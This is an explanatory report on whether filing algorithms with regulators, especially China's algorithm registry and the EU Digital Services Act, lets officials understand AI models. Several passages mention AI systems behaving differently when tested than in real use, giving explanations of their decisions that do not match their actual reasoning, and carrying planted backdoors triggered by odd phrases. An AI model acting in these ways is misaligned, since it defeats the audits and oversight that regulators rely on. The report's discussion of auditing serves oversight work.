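# Can disclosing algorithms to a state regulator solve the black-box problem?

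## What the black-box problem is and what a regulator can be shown

The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining or predicting what a trained AI model does, even for the people who built it. AI models now rank the posts people see, score job applicants and answer questions from a large part of the world's population, so governments want to know how they work. Several have made companies file forms and documents about an algorithm or model with a state regulator. An early example is China, where the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has kept a database of these filings, called an algorithm registry, since 2022. In the registry's first year, Sheehan and Du (2022) asked in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* whether regulators can "gain meaningful insight into the functioning of algorithms". The answer depends on how a model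 is made, what the company hands over, and what counts as insight.

### How training produces a model

An ordinary computer program follows rules that its programmers wrote. If a tax office's program works out the wrong refund, someone can open the code, find the line with the tax rate and see the mistake. Today's leading AI models are built with deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning as a method in which models learn tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions".

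People write the code, which fixes the model's architecture (how many adjustable numbers it has, and what arithmetic turns an input into an output). They also choose the training data, meaning the text, images or records the model will learn from, and an objective, a formula that scores how well the model is doing. Then they start the training, and the computer sets the adjustable numbers, called weights.

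For a language model it goes roughly like this. The weights begin as random numbers. The program takes a passage from the training data, say "the cat sat on the mat", holds back the last word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose "mat" gets 2%. The usual score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so here it is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. Complete confidence in the right word would score zero. Calculus then gives, for each weight, a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program moves every weight a little the other way:

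new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

After that adjustment the model might give "mat" 3%, for a loss of about 3.5. The program repeats this an enormous number of times with other passages, and the model gradually becomes good at continuing text. Developers usually add further rounds of training with different data and objectives, such as following instructions. These rounds matter more than they used to, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes much of the recent improvement in capabilities to them and to extra computing power at the time of use. A company that described only the initial training to a regulator would therefore leave out a good deal.

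The code that trains and runs a language model can be very short. In *microgpt*, a project published in February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits a complete program for training and running a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes. In *Demystifying AI*, a blog post that walks through the program, Julio counts 4,192 weights in it, compared with hundreds of billions in ChatGPT, and says the core loop is the same in both. A patient reader could get through the 200 lines in an afternoon and know exactly how the training works, but would still have very little idea what the model will write, because that depends on the text it learns from. The same code will produce things that look like first names if it is trained on a list of first names, and will attempt recipes if it is trained on recipes.

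Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code, because most of its behaviour isn't written there. An old example is Amazon's CV-screening system, which systematically disadvantaged women (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*). Amazon discovered this by testing the system. An inspector searching the code for an instruction to mark women down would presumably have found none, because the system had learned the tech industry's existing bias.

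The code and the training data together don't fully determine the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this underspecification, or model multiplicity. The result also depends on the architecture, the training settings and the random numbers used as starting weights. In principle, a regulator that had the code, the data, every setting and the starting weights could repeat the training. For a leading system, that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, based on the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure for developing one from scratch, and it would produce a second copy of the model without explaining how the model works.

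The weights do determine the model's outputs when the program runs, apart from some deliberate randomness in picking words, but they are a huge collection of unlabeled numbers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". In an ordinary network, each neuron, a small unit of calculation, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions at once, so there is no place to look up the rule for "mat" or for job applicants.

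### Three sources of opacity

The term "black box" covers several complaints that call for different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): secrecy, readers' lack of expertise, and the nature of learned models.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. New York City assigns pupils to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules with random lottery numbers. Cofone and Strandburg report that officials keep the process from parents, citing trade secrets and the fear that families would game it. People can understand priority rules and lottery numbers, so publishing the procedure would remove most of the opacity.

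An algorithm can be opaque because the reader lacks expertise. Most people, including most judges and civil servants, cannot understand code or the equations in a technical report. Experts may find the same material clear, so a regulator can fix this problem by hiring them, if it can afford the salaries.

Even when an expert can see everything, some opacity remains because of the nature of learned models. Burrell describes a mismatch between the mathematics of these models, which work with a huge number of variables at once, and the way humans reason and look for meaning. The engineer who wrote the training code faces the same mismatch as an outsider.

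Disclosure directly addresses only secrecy. The law can require a company to give a regulator documents and to write them in plain language, but this doesn't give officials the expertise to understand them. Disclosing a model's weights doesn't make them understandable either, but it does let people study them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, can't start without them.

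Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the problem of technical inscrutability. They argue that the decision-maker chooses how inscrutable a system to use, that a more explainable model often performs nearly as well, and that disclosing a system's objective or training data lets outsiders scrutinise it even when nobody can follow the calculation. They suspect that companies find the black box convenient. Their argument is persuasive for systems that score loan or job applicants, where a simpler model is often a real alternative, but weaker for large language models. The language models that OpenAI trained to be easier to interpret were much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation still had no interpretation. Disclosing objectives and data allows scrutiny of both kinds of system, but this scrutiny is about holding a company to account for its choices, which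 a regulator can do without being able to predict the model.

### What a regulator might receive

Here is what a company could hand over, roughly from least to most:

1. A summary: a short description of what the system is for and how it broadly works, sometimes no longer than a page.
2. Technical documents: fuller accounts of the architecture, the objective, the settings of the training run, the company's own test results and the risks it has identified. These vary a lot in depth, from a brief "model card" to comprehensive records of training and testing.
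3. Source code: the human-written program that trains or runs the model, without the weights. It reveals what goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect. In a hiring system, for example, it might show that the software sorts applicants by type of job, gives each a score between 0 and 1 and then applies a cut-off.
4. Training data: the material from which the model learned its weights. Access to it comes in degrees, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes between asking whether a particular book or web page is in the dataset and getting a yes or no, seeing a sample, and receiving the whole thing.
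5. Black-box access: the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. Anybody who has typed a question into ChatGPT has had this.
6. White-box access: the ability to examine and alter the weights and the model's internal activity. It includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see what changes.

The terms for access come largely from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who, as the title suggests, want auditors to have more than queries. They group summaries, documents, code and data together as outside-the-box access, because all of it is information about a model and none of it is the model. They also describe grey-box access, where the regulator sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. A developer worried about leaks can offer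 what they call de facto white-box access, under which an auditor runs any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its weights. (Usage isn't uniform. Cen and Alur count the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access.)

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. In this analogy, documents, code and data are like the car's design plans. They can reveal an obvious design flaw, but two models built the same way may behave differently, unlike cars built from the same plans, which should behave almost identically. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because whatever an auditor observes is definitely a property of the model in question.

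The list therefore only roughly ranks how much a regulator learns and how much the company gives up. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and a company can grant black-box access without revealing any of it. A later item also doesn't necessarily include the earlier ones. A regulator could have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on or why the company chose that data.

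For that reason, some proposals combine the two kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels for outside evaluators. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The middle level is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities. The highest is white-box access with comprehensive information.

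### Four meanings of insight

A regulator can have "insight" into an algorithm in at least four senses, and people often pass off evidence for one as evidence for another. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) distinguishes visibility (people know that an AI system is present), openness about how developers built it, and explainability. Prediction should be treated as a separate, fourth sense.

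The most basic thing a regulator can be shown is that a system exists, who runs it, and what they use it for. An official can't ask questions about an algorithm they have never heard of, and even a one-page summary can provide this information.

Someone can know how a system was made, including its data, architecture, objective and tests, without knowing its consequences. Cen and Alur give an example. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Facebook chose this weight but did not notice until 2019 that the change amplified emotional content. Its own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside auditor who saw the weight earlier might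 have asked Facebook to justify it, which would have been useful, but could not have predicted the effects from the number alone.

Predicting a system's behaviour means saying in advance how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried yet. If a regulator tries 1,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that would be up to about 3,000 failures daily. Even this bound holds only if the test requests resemble what real users send and the model behaves the same way under test. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in actual use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish the two settings. A regulator may therefore be able to forecast a model's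 average behaviour fairly well but its worst behaviour only poorly.

Explaining a system's output means identifying what actually produced it, which is different from predicting what the system will do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, and could predict its effect on a headache quite well, before anyone worked out how it acts. Conversely, an investigator might trace one rejected loan application to one faulty input and still be unable to predict how the system will treat the next thousand applicants. An explanation also has to be true of the model, not just plausible. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the reasoning that led to the output, so a regulator can't rely on asking the model.

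Which sense matters depends on what the regulator is trying to do. To decide whether a model is safe to release, it needs to predict the model's behavior. Someone turned down for a job will want an explanation. A court deciding whether a company acted negligently or on purpose may care most about how the company made the system. Cen and Alur note that intent matters to culpability in much of US law, but that the trained model itself gives no insight into the developers' process and reasoning.

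## What China's algorithm registry collects

To register an algorithm in China, a company first fills in a form on a website run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). For a news feed or a delivery app, officials mostly just check the paperwork. They test public chatbots themselves, and can keep sending a chatbot back until they are satisfied with its answers.

### Who has to file

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and still apply. They cover algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, and algorithms that make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets which order. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview for companies from the law firm Han Kun, lists news feeds, short video, search rankings and shopping recommendations as typical cases.

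A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Roughly, this means the service could sway what many people think or get them to act together, but the regulations don't define either phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, and write that in practice the requirement covers every public-facing AI service, including those built abroad.

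A company must file within ten working days of starting the service, so the rules as worded let it launch before filing. It must report any later change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of shutting the service down.

China has long kept registers of this sort, as Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the registry, describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). They cover everything from construction projects to the colour of each car. Most entries contain only a name and a few details, and the registers are explicitly not licences. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advert on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The legal academic Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, neither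 the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. Liu wanted the registry to settle what an algorithm was actually doing, which is hard to establish from a form.

### The form

The filing has two stages, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for local companies. A company first files information about itself, and can file an algorithm only after officials have accepted that information. Pi and colleagues list the required documents as a business licence, the legal representative's identity papers, a signed letter of commitment, and the identity papers and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm, whom the CAC can then contact.

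For the algorithm itself, much of the public evidence comes from a user manual that the CAC posted on the filing website in February 2022, with screenshots of many of the pages. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article from that August, goes through it field by field. The company enters:

- The product: its name, how people get to it, what kind of users it serves, whether they must register under their real names, and a description of each function in under 500 Chinese characters.
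- Basic facts about the algorithm: its type, name, launch date, version number and field of application, plus two uploads of up to 20 MB each. One is a security self-assessment and the other is the text that the company proposes to make public.
- Detailed attributes: a description of up to 200 characters, a use chosen from a menu, the kind of data that goes in, and a yes or no on whether this includes biometric or identity information.
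- Training data: the names and brief descriptions of any open-source datasets and of the company's own.
- Strategy, and risks and how the company prevents them: the manual has headings for these pages but no screenshots, so outsiders don't know what companies have to write there.

Two hundred Chinese characters make about a paragraph of English, which is too short to describe how a large recommendation system works. Anything substantial has to be in the self-assessment or on the pages the manual leaves out.

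When the CAC published its first filings in August 2022, the international press reported that Chinese technology companies had shared details of their algorithms. Bloomberg added that it wasn't clear how much of their underlying software they might have revealed in private. Sheehan and Du went through the manual that year and concluded that companies tell the CAC more than the public filings suggest, because they have to name each training dataset and its source. But companies hand over less than some people had assumed. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government gets the code or direct access to the algorithm, and wrote that further reporting supported this.

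Sources disagree about whether companies must disclose their training data. Pekingnology reads the same manual as making that part optional, so a company could leave it blank. Pi and colleagues, who also drew on the CAC's later templates and standards, count data sources and model architecture among the core information required. Their account is more recent, and a company that wants its filing accepted probably fills in the fields even if they are optional. The disagreement matters little for generative AI, since a national standard (discussed below) calls for records of where the training data came from. The field holds only a name and a short description, so an official can see which dataset to ask about but not what the model learned from it.

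### The security self-assessment

The self-assessment is potentially the most informative document in the filing, and in 2022 outsiders knew almost nothing about it. Sheehan and Du thought it could be "anything from cursory to comprehensive". They compared the filings with model cards, the short public descriptions that many Western developers publish. Model cards tend to concentrate on how well a model performs, often for different demographic groups, while the Chinese filing concentrates on security. (The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so translations of these documents vary.)

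Pi and colleagues compared the CAC's seven templates for the self-assessment, which cover different types of algorithm. In all seven, the company has to explain how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The other requirements depend on the type of algorithm. A company with a recommendation, search or ranking algorithm describes how it keeps content diverse. One with a scheduling algorithm has to evaluate the algorithm's decisions, which no other template requires. Generative AI companies describe the security of the model and its data.

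Tailoring the form to the type of algorithm is more thoughtful than using a single form for everything, and it makes filings of the same type easier to compare. But the company still assesses its own algorithms, so it won't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Facebook, for example, took about two years to notice that its feed was promoting angry posts.

### What the public sees

The public gets a small part of all this. Most of the first thirty filings came to a single page with six short fields, such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". One was for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. Sheehan and Du quote its description, in which Weibo adds up "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies by an "interaction rate coefficient". Written out, that is:

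hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have roughly guessed the formula. No one could use the formula to predict what will top the list tomorrow without knowing how Weibo measures each term.

Some filings are fuller, such as the one for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which runs to several paragraphs in Pekingnology's translation. A deep learning model uses information about the user's device, location and behaviour (such as clicks, viewing time, likes and searches) to estimate how likely the user is to interact with each piece of content. The system then sorts and spreads out the results. To stop people getting stuck in an "information cocoon", it also mixes in some random content and some categories they don't often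 watch. The filing is a decent outline of a modern recommendation system, but it contains no figure for how much unfamiliar content is mixed in and no description of how the model makes its estimates.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, gave more specific information. A magazine exposé in 2020 had described couriers running red lights to meet delivery times set by algorithms, and the 2022 rules included an article to protect such workers. According to Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment history, Meituan wrote in its public filing that its algorithm produces four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. This claim is useful to a regulator because an official could check it against a week of orders. Sheehan doesn't establish whether the changes improved couriers' working lives, and the anecdotal evidence he cites suggests their work remained gruelling.

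The CAC keeps the rest private because of concerns over trade secrets. It publishes the entries in batches as Word documents that can't be searched together, so a researcher has to download and combine them by hand.

### A stricter track for generative AI

On paper, generative AI goes through the same process. Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) extended the filing duty in January 2023. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which followed that August, refer companies back to the 2022 procedure.

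In practice, officials built a second process alongside the registry. The fullest account in English is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers, who had guided AI companies through filing, described a "dual registration system" in which the ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality, but makers of public-facing generative AI products then had to complete a much harder large-model filing. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

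Bit Wise lists five attachments to a large-model filing: a longer security self-assessment, the service agreement that users accept, the company's data annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords, and the questions it uses to test the model. The annotation rules are the instructions the company gives to the people who label training data. These rules and the keyword list are revealing because they record in detail what the company wants the model to say and not to say.

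The company also gives officials accounts so that they can test the model before release. If the officials don't like the results, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can keep adjusting the model and trying again, though for some companies this could take a long time.

Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on some points, including whether provincial offices did their own testing or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide, which is an official account and appears to be more recent, gives a clear sequence for that city:

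1. The company reports to the provincial internet regulator and receives the form.
2. It prepares the documents, evaluates the model itself and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model doesn't pass, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model according to the office's feedback, and submits again.
4. The provincial office sends the case up to the national CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. If it approves, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to file again.

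According to the same guide, companies have to supply two kinds of test account, one with the content-review layer and one without. Many chatbots have such a layer, a filter that blocks certain questions before they reach the model or removes certain answers before the user sees them. The two accounts let officials compare roughly what the public will see with what the model itself writes. If a chatbot behaves well only with the filter on, officials can tell that the good behavior comes from the filter and that the model still has the tendency they were worried about. This is a good test, and no written description of the model could replace it.

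A company that builds an app, such as a homework helper, on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simplified registration with the local office. The Guangzhou municipal government doesn't require a security assessment report for these apps. The simpler process may be partly a response to workload. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough process for high-risk models.

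Neither Bit Wise nor the Guangzhou municipal government lists source code or weights among the materials. For a chatbot, the CAC gets a large set of documents and black-box access.

### Registration or licence

Experts disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan, in his Carnegie Endowment history, writes that regulators began treating the process "more like a licensing regime" in 2023 by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Pi and colleagues go further and call the whole system pre-market approval.

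*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu, 2025), a Chinese law article on the 2022 rules, describes the legal nature of a filing as disputed and the required contents as unclear. Liu argues that the law should treat filing as an administrative fact, which roughly means an act of record-keeping rather than a grant of permission.

The disagreement arises partly because practice differs from the written rules, and partly because the two tracks work differently. The ten-day rule makes sense only for a register, and the process for recommendation algorithms still looks like one. For public chatbots, the evidence mostly supports Sheehan, since officials test the model before launch and can hold it back, whatever the rules call this. Pi and colleagues note that the repeated in-person consultations and tests have no explicit legal basis, which helps explain why someone reading only the regulations would miss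 them.

Other companies help enforce the system. Some app stores have removed apps that didn't comply and now require a filing number for new ones. In November 2026 Apple added a page to its developer website where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

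The distinction between registration and approval matters for the black-box problem because the two require different things of officials. A register is useful to officials only if they learn something from the documents. If they can also refuse approval, they don't need to understand the model at all, because they can ask it a question and tell the company to fix an answer they dislike.

### The tests in the national standard

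A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests that companies prepare for. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filings. The drafters came from state institutes and universities, and from companies that have to file, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

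These are the main thresholds:

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, with no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
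| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | At least 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The 5% limit determines whether a company may use a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. An internet forum with objectionable material in 3% of its posts would qualify. The company then has to filter everything it has collected, and the 96% mark applies to the training data as a whole. In a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items, that allows up to 160 bad ones. For outputs, 100 bad answers in 1,000 would still pass. These thresholds limit how often failures may occur without ruling them out,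 though how much such samples can detect and how much a pass proves are separate questions.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering. This is consistent with the unfiltered test accounts in Guangzhou, which would let officials measure that output.

An acceptable answer must avoid 31 listed risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property and revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, apply to sensitive uses like medical information.

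Nearly all of these risks concern content that an assessor could judge by reading the answer. The list doesn't cover a model that behaves differently under test, resists correction or takes harmful actions as an agent, unless that behaviour produces forbidden text. The company's question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose how to spread the remaining 870 or more.

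The refusal tests are meant to stop a chatbot from getting a very good score by declining to discuss anything sensitive. The questions it should not refuse include at least 20 each on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoids every question about China would fail.

The standard also requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. This is the only threshold in the document that directly addresses the black-box problem, since ordinary test questions would almost certainly miss the trigger. But it is a weak one, because the standard doesn't say how often to check, which method to use or what counts as a clean result. The assessor reads the company's technical plans and training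 records rather than looking for backdoors in the model. The company passes if it has a plan for finding and handling backdoors and records of having done so.

Much of the assessment relies on the company's own records, though the assessor also tests data and outputs directly. For data sources, the assessor draws at least 10% of the company's sampling records and checks the percentages in them. For model updates, the assessor checks that the company has a record of reassessing the model afterwards. According to CSET's introduction to the translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in Chinese AI and how quickly companies replace their models.

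### How many filings there are

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other entities in the registry as of November 2025. About 67% were generative AI services, and another 20% were generative AI that companies supply to other businesses as technical support. The remaining 740 or so include the recommendation algorithms for which the CAC set up the registry. Three-quarters of the entities had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23.

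Large-model filings are counted separately and are much fewer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It separately counted 955 apps that went through the simplified registration. The filing total was 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). So the CAC accepted 497 more in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October.

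Adding 5,822 and 1,245 together could count the same product twice, because a company typically completes the algorithm filing first and the large-model filing afterwards. One model can also have more than one entry. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice on the algorithm track, once for its public app and once for business customers.

The number of entries a company has in the algorithm registry doesn't indicate how important its models are. DeepSeek, whose model startled the industry in January 2025, had only two. The first appeared in June 2024, so the CAC had the company on file seven months before the launch. The public part of that entry would have looked much like thousands of others.

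### What officials learn from reading and from testing

The CAC learns from documents that a system exists, who is responsible for it, what it is for and how many people use it each month. It also receives the company's account of how the system was made: the datasets, architecture, annotation rules, blocked words and risks the company has considered. For a large model, this can give a detailed picture of the company's intentions. But all of it comes from the company, and Pi and colleagues write that outsiders can't easily observe how officials verify it or whether they have the capacity to.

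With a test account, officials can check for themselves how the model behaves. But they learn only about the subjects they ask about, and the CAC hasn't published its questions. The people Bit Wise interviewed all expected content security to be "front and center". The CAC therefore probably knows roughly how often a chatbot mishandles politically sensitive questions, but it may know very little about other things, such as how reliable the chatbot's medical advice is.

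A model may also pass because it has been prepared for the test questions. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the final test draws on the same questions, a good score partly reflects that preparation. Officials can avoid this by writing their own questions, and they may already do so.

Fine-tuning can remove a bad answer without anyone learning why the model gave it. The company trains the model further until the answer changes, and the model passes when officials ask again.

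Officials have less information about recommendation algorithms, whose review Pi and colleagues describe as a procedural check through the online system. The CAC can read Weibo's account of its hot search list and Douyin's account of its feed, including the parts that aren't public. An official would have to open the app to see what either algorithm does with a particular story.

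## What European and American law lets governments demand

Chinese companies have to file information about their algorithms without being asked. EU officials mostly have to request information, but they can demand things a Chinese filing doesn't include, such as source code. American states collect safety plans, incident reports and summaries of training data, but their new AI laws don't give them access to the models. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments for now.

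### Routine reports under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervises these companies together with the regulator of the country where each has its European base.

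Every year these companies must assess the risks of their services, including those from their recommendation algorithms, which the DSA calls recommender systems. They must also pay for an independent audit. The Commission receives both reports. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the auditors must describe what they examined and how, and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If they couldn't audit something, they must explain why.

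The risk assessment is weak because the company largely decides what to put in it. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress and sexualise photos of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual reports X has filed treated Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

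### What the Commission can demand from a platform

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to a legal duty to open the black box. If the Commission or the national regulator asks, platforms must "explain the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing of their algorithmic systems", according to the final wording reproduced in *Art. 40 DSA* by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

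But a company can only explain what it understands, and it may not understand why its model showed one post to a million people. The duty to explain testing may be more useful. Platforms commonly test a change on a fraction of their users before releasing it to everyone, and the results are evidence about behaviour, like Facebook's internal findings on angry posts.

Under the same article, the Commission can demand any data it needs to check compliance. Academics can also get data if a national regulator has vetted them. A company can object that an academic's request endangers its trade secrets, and suggest an alternative. It has no such procedure for the Commission's requests, and the Commission only has to take "due account" of the company's secrets.

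Three further articles give the Commission stronger tools:

- Article 67 covers requests for information. The Commission can send a simple request, in which case it can fine the company for a misleading answer but not for silence. Or it can issue a formal decision, and then it can fine the company for not replying too.
- Article 69 covers inspections. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, seal offices and question staff. They can also require access to the company's algorithms and explanations of them, as the compliance firm Prighter's copy of the law, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, sets out. If the company resists, the police can help them in.
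- Article 72 covers monitoring. The Commission can order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, make the company keep documents, and appoint outside experts to help.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA's main rules and up to 1% for giving a misleading reply or refusing an inspection. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company defies a formal demand. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, the maximum penalties would be €600 million, €100 million and about €1.4 million a day.

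None of these articles mentions model weights. An order for access to an "algorithm" could plausibly include the trained model, since the code alone would reveal little about a modern recommender, but no public case seems to have settled the question.

### The demands to X and what followed

The Commission used some of these powers against X in January 2025. It had been investigating the platform since December 2023, according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*, and now wanted to know more about its recommender system. It made three demands:

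1. X had to hand over internal documents about the recommender by 15 February. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*, reported that the Commission was looking at recent changes to the algorithm and at the prominence X gave to certain accounts.
2. X had to preserve its internal documents about planned changes to the design and operation of the algorithms, through to the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system* describes this as a retention order.
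3. X had to give the Commission access to some of its APIs, the interfaces through which outside software can request data from the platform.

The demands complement each other. The documents cover what X meant the recommender to do, and the retention order bars X from discarding the history of later changes. Data from the APIs lets officials measure for themselves how far posts from particular accounts spread, which is evidence of what the recommender did with real posts. To feed it posts of their own and see how it ranks them, officials would need access to the recommender itself, which the data doesn't give them.

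The results so far are limited. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA's content rules. The fine did not concern X's recommender, and the Commission did not have to understand a learned model to impose it. The case was based on preliminary findings that the European Commission (2024) had sent X six months before it made the three demands. Those findings concerned Articles 25, 39 and 40(12), which cover deceptive design (the blue checkmarks that anyone could buy), the public archive of adverts, and researchers' access to public data.

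X has since promised to improve the archive and to give eligible researchers free access to public data. The Commission approved this plan in July 2026 (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, partly because of its audit arrangements. X is also challenging the fine in court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

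In January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender systems and opened a separate investigation into Grok, as it set out in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extended inquiry also covers a recommender based on Grok, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The documents X handed over in February 2025 may therefore describe a system that X has since changed a great deal. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any finding about X's recommender in the nearly two years since its demands.

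The European Commission has got further with TikTok. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA, because the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. The press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), describes a pattern that someone could detect by using the app. The Commission can object to that pattern, and to how TikTok assessed the risk, without explaining how the model picks each video.

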